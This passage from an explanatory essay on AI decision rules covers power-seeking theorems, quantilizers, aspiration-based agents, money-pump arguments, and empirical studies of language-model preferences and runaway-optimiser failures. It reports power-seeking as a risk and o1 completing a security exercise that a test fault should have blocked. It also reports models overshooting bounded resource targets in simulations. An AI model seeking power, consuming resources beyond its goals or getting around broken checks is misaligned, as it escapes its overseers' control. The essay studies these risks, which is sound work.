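Turner and Tadepalli also consider the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, an older learning program, can't learn to leave the first room, so changing its rewards doesn't make it leave. Changing the rewards can probably direct Go-Explore, a better explorer, to many different rooms and treasures. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, which would make power-seeking more common in the resulting systems.

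Like the earlier theorems, this is a statement about most settings, so Thorstad's objection that we can't infer much about a particular agent still applies. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that we will build machines that seek power over the world, and that the danger may not arise if a machine shares human interests or chooses in a way that isn't retargetable. Giving a threshold rule a fixed default makes it less retargetable, because the machine then favours one plan regardless of small differences in utility. Another approach is to make the choice depend on what people would ordinarily do.

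### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an optimiser whose task is to win money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. Human traders rarely cause crashes, so a machine that stayed fairly close to their behaviour would rarely cause one either.

Let D(a) be the probability that some ordinary way of acting, such as that of a human engineer, leads to plan a. A quantilizer first ranks all plans by expected utility. It goes down the list from the top until the probabilities of the plans under D add up to a fraction q, and discards the rest. It then picks one of the remaining plans at random, with probability D(a)/q. If the last plan would take the total above q, the quantilizer counts only the part of its probability that fits. The probability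 Q(a) that it picks any given plan therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does in ways the utility function leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all plans:

sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the ordinary way of acting. The expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is therefore at most ten times that from the people it imitates, however badly its designers specified the utility function.

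Suppose there are only two plans, a full shell and a shell with a gap for Earth, and that engineers who built a shell would leave the gap in all but one case in a million. The full shell scores higher, so the quantilizer ranks it first.

| q | Chance that the quantilizer builds the full shell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 or less | Certain |

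With q = 1 the machine imitates the engineers, and with a small enough q it is an optimiser. The protection comes from how the engineers ordinarily act, so if they closed the gap half of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would always close it.

We could also combine softmax with ordinary behaviour by multiplying each plan's softmax weight by D(a). *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that this rule and the quantilizer belong to one family, whose members all try to score highly while staying close to the base distribution D but measure closeness differently. The combined rule would leave the full shell's probability at almost exactly one in a million, because its lead over the gap is so small. But at a temperature of 0.001, a lead of 1 would multiply a rare plan's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never multiplies a plan's probability by more than 100,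 however well the plan scores.

No other rule with the same limit on its use of unusual plans gets a higher expected utility. A rule that exceeds this limit to favour one plan has a weaker guarantee against harm. Suppose a rule chooses plan a with probability S(a) greater than D(a)/q. All the hidden harm could lie in that plan. If ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 1, the plan could do 1/D(a) units of harm, and the rule's expected harm would be S(a)/D(a), which is more than 1/q. If people never follow the plan, the harm could be unlimited. This also counts against rules that maximise the sum of a usefulness score and a score for resembling human behaviour, since they may still select a single rare plan.

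A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to turn into an optimiser. Replacing itself with one might score very highly, but if ordinary people almost never do anything like this, the bound keeps the quantilizer unlikely to do it.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers hidden harms, but not a mixture of hidden harms and hidden benefits. Suppose the better-scoring half of ordinary plans each do a million units of hidden harm and the other half each do a million of hidden good, so ordinary behaviour averages zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps only the harmful half, and the million could be any number. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that only pure imitation has a guarantee if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. If the hidden harm has a limit but the hidden benefit doesn't, the best guarantee comes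 from either imitating or optimising, depending on the numbers. *When to use quantilization* argues that unlimited effects in both directions are the realistic assumption for a machine with a fully general task, because its actions could have consequences far into the future.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep hopping and cover distance. The optimiser leaned forward and fell over. In another, a car that should have driven to a finish line earned points for being far to the right, and the optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill. In the third, a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from hundreds or thousands of recorded human attempts and did better than the optimisers at the real aim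 in all three games.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that a real quantilizer learns only from samples of human behaviour and only approximates the distribution it is supposed to follow. These experiments support quantilizing as a way to avoid gross exploitation of a bad score, but give little reason to prefer it to copying people.

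Repeated choices weaken the bound. If a machine quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten choices can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. The machine could avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but that would require ranking an enormous number of plans and estimating how likely people are to follow each one.

Someone also has to supply the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is probably safe, while a search for the most extreme apple might return the rotten one. But we have to know that most of the heap is sound. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, we don't know how to write down a distribution that we could sample many times without ever getting a bad result. One alternative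 is to train a model on human actions, but there are no human actions to learn from for building a shell around the Sun. The figure of one in a million for the engineers would therefore be a guess about what people would do with powers they have never had.

Even a well-made quantilizer gives up some ability. Arbital points out that it will tend to miss good long-term outcomes that are very unlikely under ordinary behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting how strongly a system optimises would restrict all its planning and significantly reduce performance, and doesn't expect the safety benefit to be worth the loss. In a reply to a reader, an author of a post on risk-averse AI by the research organisation Forethought called quantilizers "a cool idea" but described how to train one as an open problem.

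### Aiming for a set amount

An *aspiration-based* agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, or fall within a range, instead of making it as high as possible. Armstrong's agent with the target of nine paperclips was similar. If the best available plan has an expected value of M and the worst has m, the agent can always reach any target t in between. It follows the best plan with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p, where

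p = (t − m) / (M − m)

For a machine that should collect half of the Sun's light, this means tossing a coin between building a full shell and building none. The expected amount of light is right, but there is an even chance of darkening Earth. Researchers therefore look for less extreme ways to reach the target. At each step, the agent can work out the lowest and highest totals that each action could still lead to. It picks one action that would fall somewhat short and one that would somewhat overshoot, and randomises between them so that the average is right. It then sets a new target for the next step based on what happened. If its model of the world is correct, it can keep to the overall target without using the most extreme plan.

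*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) deals with agents that have targets for several quantities. A designer could use this to limit side effects by giving the machine a target for the light that reaches Earth as well as for the light it collects. But the designer would then have made Earth's light one of the machine's goals, and even an argmax optimiser would spare Earth if its utility function rewarded leaving that light alone.

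The main advantage of a target is that many plans usually meet it, so the designer can choose among them by other criteria, such as changing the surroundings as little as possible. An optimiser usually has only one best plan, which leaves no such choice. But having a choice doesn't by itself favour humans. A fixed half-shell could meet a target of half the Sun's light and leave Earth dark for half of every year. If the target were all the light, only the full shell would meet it.

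### Would a capable machine abandon these rules?

Critics of these rules sometimes argue that a capable machine would drop them, because an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can lose out for no benefit. Luce's coffee drinker, for example, is open to a money pump. After accepting 400 swaps, he would pay ten pence to get his first cup back. The trader can then start again, and the drinker is certain to lose ten pence each time.

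The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument from money pumps into three premises and rejects all of them:

- agents that violate any of the axioms of expected utility theory are open to money pumps;
- highly capable AI will not be open to money pumps;
- knowing that an AI acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

Bales objects to the opening premise because nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent may pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 1 per cent chance, a 0.1 per cent chance, or any smaller chance. This looks strange, but the agent doesn't lose for certain, since it gets a slightly lower risk for its penny. A machine that gave infinite weight to some kind of suffering might behave like this without being any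 easier to exploit.

He has several reasons to doubt that capable machines will avoid money pumps. Companies compete fiercely, but many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if no member's own preferences form a cycle. Companies keep this system, presumably because nobody exploits it much or because voting has other benefits.

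A money pump also works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, can offer the right trades and wants to. An agent whose preferences obey every axiom can still lose money to fraud or threats. Designers might therefore do better to work on making a machine harder to deceive. Bales adds that obeying the axioms in every possible situation may take more computation than any machine could do, though a machine could obey them approximately.

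Machines that design their own successors might have a further reason to keep their preferences unchanged. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it builds a successor without this cycle, the successor might prefer A to C and pay to get A. The original machine prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be paying for something worse.

We can find a utility function to fit any behaviour, even a robot's twitching, so knowing only that a machine maximises utility doesn't let us predict what it will do. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have got what it wanted each time, if it preferred a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. To make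 predictions, we also need to know something about the machine's goals, for example that they are fairly simple or resemble those that current training methods produce.

Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that people's efforts to make AI capable will probably push it towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that it meets often or where others are likely to exploit it. This could matter for the threshold machine, which could lose its whole shell by granting one gap after another. But the machine could prevent that without becoming an exact optimiser, by keeping a running total of what it has given up and stopping at one part in a million.

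Avoiding money pumps does not require a machine to prefer the full shell either. Like the moderate person who has enough, it could consistently be indifferent between two shells that were certain to work, or it could rank the shell with a gap higher. In either case, a trader could not exploit the machine by offering it the last half-billionth of the Sun's light.

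## Do existing AI systems choose this way?

A chess program such as Stockfish is close to an argmax optimiser. It searches possible sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead use softmax over tokens (words or parts of words). The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The program then draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process doesn't involve listing outcomes in the world or ranking them by utility.

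Developers can switch off the randomness so that the program always takes the most probable token. This is an argmax over single tokens, so it doesn't always find even the most probable sentence. Suppose a sentence can start with word A (probability 0.6) or word B (0.4), and the most probable ending has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The most probable sentence starts with B, since 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the program starts with A.

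Training doesn't install a utility function. Developers first train the model to predict text, then score its answers and adjust its internal numbers to make highly scored answers more likely. The finished model doesn't have to contain or calculate the score. A model rewarded for correct sums may aim at correct answers, or it may just have habits that usually produce them, and its behaviour in training could be the same in both cases. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise warn against confusing a reward model, a program that imitates human scoring, with a language model's own values.

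A model's behaviour could still resemble maximising. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the useful test is to fit a function to some of the model's choices and see whether it predicts the rest.

### A utility function for a chatbot

Mazeika and colleagues did this with 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, because order can affect the answer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a random variation σ(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible under the formula

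P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into a half.

Unlike argmax, this formula depends on the size of the difference. If x leads y by 0.1 and both have a σ of 1, the model chooses x only 53 per cent of the time. It chooses x 76 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1 and almost always when σ is 0.01, so the formula approaches argmax as σ shrinks. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive answers, which brings them closer to argmax, but a lead of half a billionth would still be far too small to show up in such a test.

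The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Preference cycles made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples in the largest models. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, they valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election at roughly the average of their values for the individual candidates winning.

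To test whether models value things as means to an end, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. One starting point might have a 70 per cent chance of leading to the good ending and the other 20 per cent. The larger the model, the more closely its preferences between starting points matched the endings those points were likely to lead to. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones.

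They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance if there are many options, but an exact optimiser with those utilities would name that option every time.

A model's utilities for different amounts of a good, such as lives saved, often fitted a logarithmic curve very well. Logarithmic utility alone wouldn't make a model stop at some number, just as it wouldn't stop the shell-building machine.

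These results are good evidence that large models answer questions about outcomes in an orderly way, but weaker evidence that the models pursue those outcomes, because nearly all the answers were a single letter and nothing happened as a result.

### One ranking or several

Several studies from 2026 question how stable these preferences are. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four sets of 50 items. The models compared two items at a time, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should kill, the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life.

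If a model has one ranking and adds random noise to it, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than noise could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

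Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. This could happen because millions of people with incompatible values wrote the text it learned from. The model as a whole would then behave like the company board whose majority votes formed a cycle.

The explanation doesn't fit every case. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture gave practically all the weight to one ranking. Some models also seemed to have several rankings of cities by population, although only one is correct, so patchy knowledge may look like conflicting values in this test. The study also contradicts Mazeika and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. A model that picked A over C only 70 per cent of the time in the example would break the rule without producing a cycle, and Mazeika and colleagues found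 the low rate of cycles in the largest models.

Other experiments changed the context of a choice. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model picked a premium option more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one more than tripled the rate of premium choices. An optimiser could have a good reason to respond to that description, since a treat serves a different purpose. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account also raised the rate, by 36 per cent, though it is harder to see why the payment method would matter to an optimiser.

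*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also found large inconsistencies, and noted that people are inconsistent too. Unstable preferences therefore don't distinguish a language model from a human, though they do distinguish both from an optimiser with a fixed utility function. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to standard questionnaires with moves in strategic games. In the questionnaires, the models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in the games.

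### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model's utilities guided its behaviour, it should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted a ranking to each model's choices between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had set aside for testing.

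They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt.

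| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often its work won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong urging to do well | No urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

An optimiser that valued the promised outcomes and believed the offer would try to win for any gain, however small. The 76.8 per cent shows that the models could do better work than they did by default. Yet offering them outcomes they ranked highly made no detectable difference to their work, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than an offer of nothing. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't help either.

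The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, in which case the results would reveal little about what the models value. The last row of the table is some evidence against this, because promises involving harmful causes did make the work worse. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so those prompts may have triggered a trained aversion instead of a calculation about consequences. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models available, and they accept that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings.

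There is some evidence that they do. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. In a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model's preferences may therefore affect which tasks it takes on and when it gives up, without affecting how well it writes.

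### Goals with a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for runaway maximising in 100-step simulations of tasks where more is not always better. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could consume to raise the quantity, or consume nothing and wait for the quantity to fall. Both models mostly succeeded, so they could pursue a satiable goal without overshooting it.

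With two such quantities, runs often went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their target of 100 for about 40 steps. It then began to consume too much of one, which ended 227 above its target. In another run the excess reached 10,978. The model had access to the numbers throughout, and the prompt stated that its rewards would be based on them.

In a further task, the model divided ten units between two goals at each step, and each extra unit of a goal earned less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing them fairly evenly, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the reward for each goal were the logarithm of its total, another unit of the second goal would by then have been worth seven times as much as another of the first. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved performance but didn't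 prevent all such failures.

In these failures, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose say resemble runaway optimisers, the models did badly on the measure they had been told to improve. Their totals do look like those of a paperclip maximiser, but an argmax optimiser with the stated rewards would have stayed near the targets and divided its ten units more evenly.

The way the numbers grew suggests a different cause. In the run that reached 10,978, GPT-4o mini's consumption went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, and near the end 310, 315, 320, 325. The supply was unlimited, so a system maximising consumption would have requested an enormous amount at once. But a model that predicts text might well continue a series of numbers from its own earlier answers. In the other run, the first goal's share rose similarly, from 5 to 6, 7, 8 and 9, and eventually stayed at the maximum of 10.

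The researchers call this self-imitation and list it among several possible explanations, but they don't claim to know the mechanism. They don't report how often each failure occurred, and more capable models have since appeared. Their runs show that giving a model a bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. A system that kept consuming resources out of habit could harm people, but we couldn't predict what it would take by working out which plan had the highest expected utility.

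*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, gives a related test called Vending-Bench as an example with an open-ended goal. In this test, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business over very long periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. These systems could pursue money for a while, but not as consistently as an optimiser would.

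### Does training reward persistence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects further training to change this. Developers train reasoning models by having them work through hard problems step by step and reinforcing the steps that lead to correct answers. This teaches a model to notice errors, go back and try another approach, as a persistent person does. His example is OpenAI's o1, which completed a computer security exercise even though a fault in the test should have made it impossible.

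Stockfish fights for every pawn as part of searching for a win, though it has no feelings about pawns. Developers could build a version that gave away a pawn when a win was certain, but Yudkowsky points out that it would be no simpler. He thinks a model that solves hard problems but gives up at unexpected obstacles would likewise be no simpler than one that keeps going. Developers might train a model to be relentless only on ordinary problems, but he doubts that this would last once the model was clever enough to reflect on its training. Companies that want to sell cures for cancer would also replace a model that gave up easily, just as they would replace one that ran away.

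This is a plausible account of why models persist, and it doesn't require them to have a utility function. But a model can persist at an assigned task without seeking ever more resources. The security exercise had a definite end, so a model could try everything to reach it and then stop. To conclude that a model would build the shell around the Sun, we must also assume that more energy would always improve its best plan. Training on hard problems might produce a model with a goal that more energy always helps it achieve, or one that works tirelessly on whatever people give it and pursues nothing else.

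Good behaviour in tests is also limited evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' stated preferences tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force. That is reassuring about how the models answer questions, but they had no chance to seize anything. Yudkowsky compares such a system to an easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe. Nobody has ever offered the friend the universe, so we can't tell from his quiet life what he would do with it, nor can we infer that he secretly wants it. Tests with more realistic opportunities could tell us more, but a system that behaved well when it could gain a little might still choose differently when it could gain a great deal.
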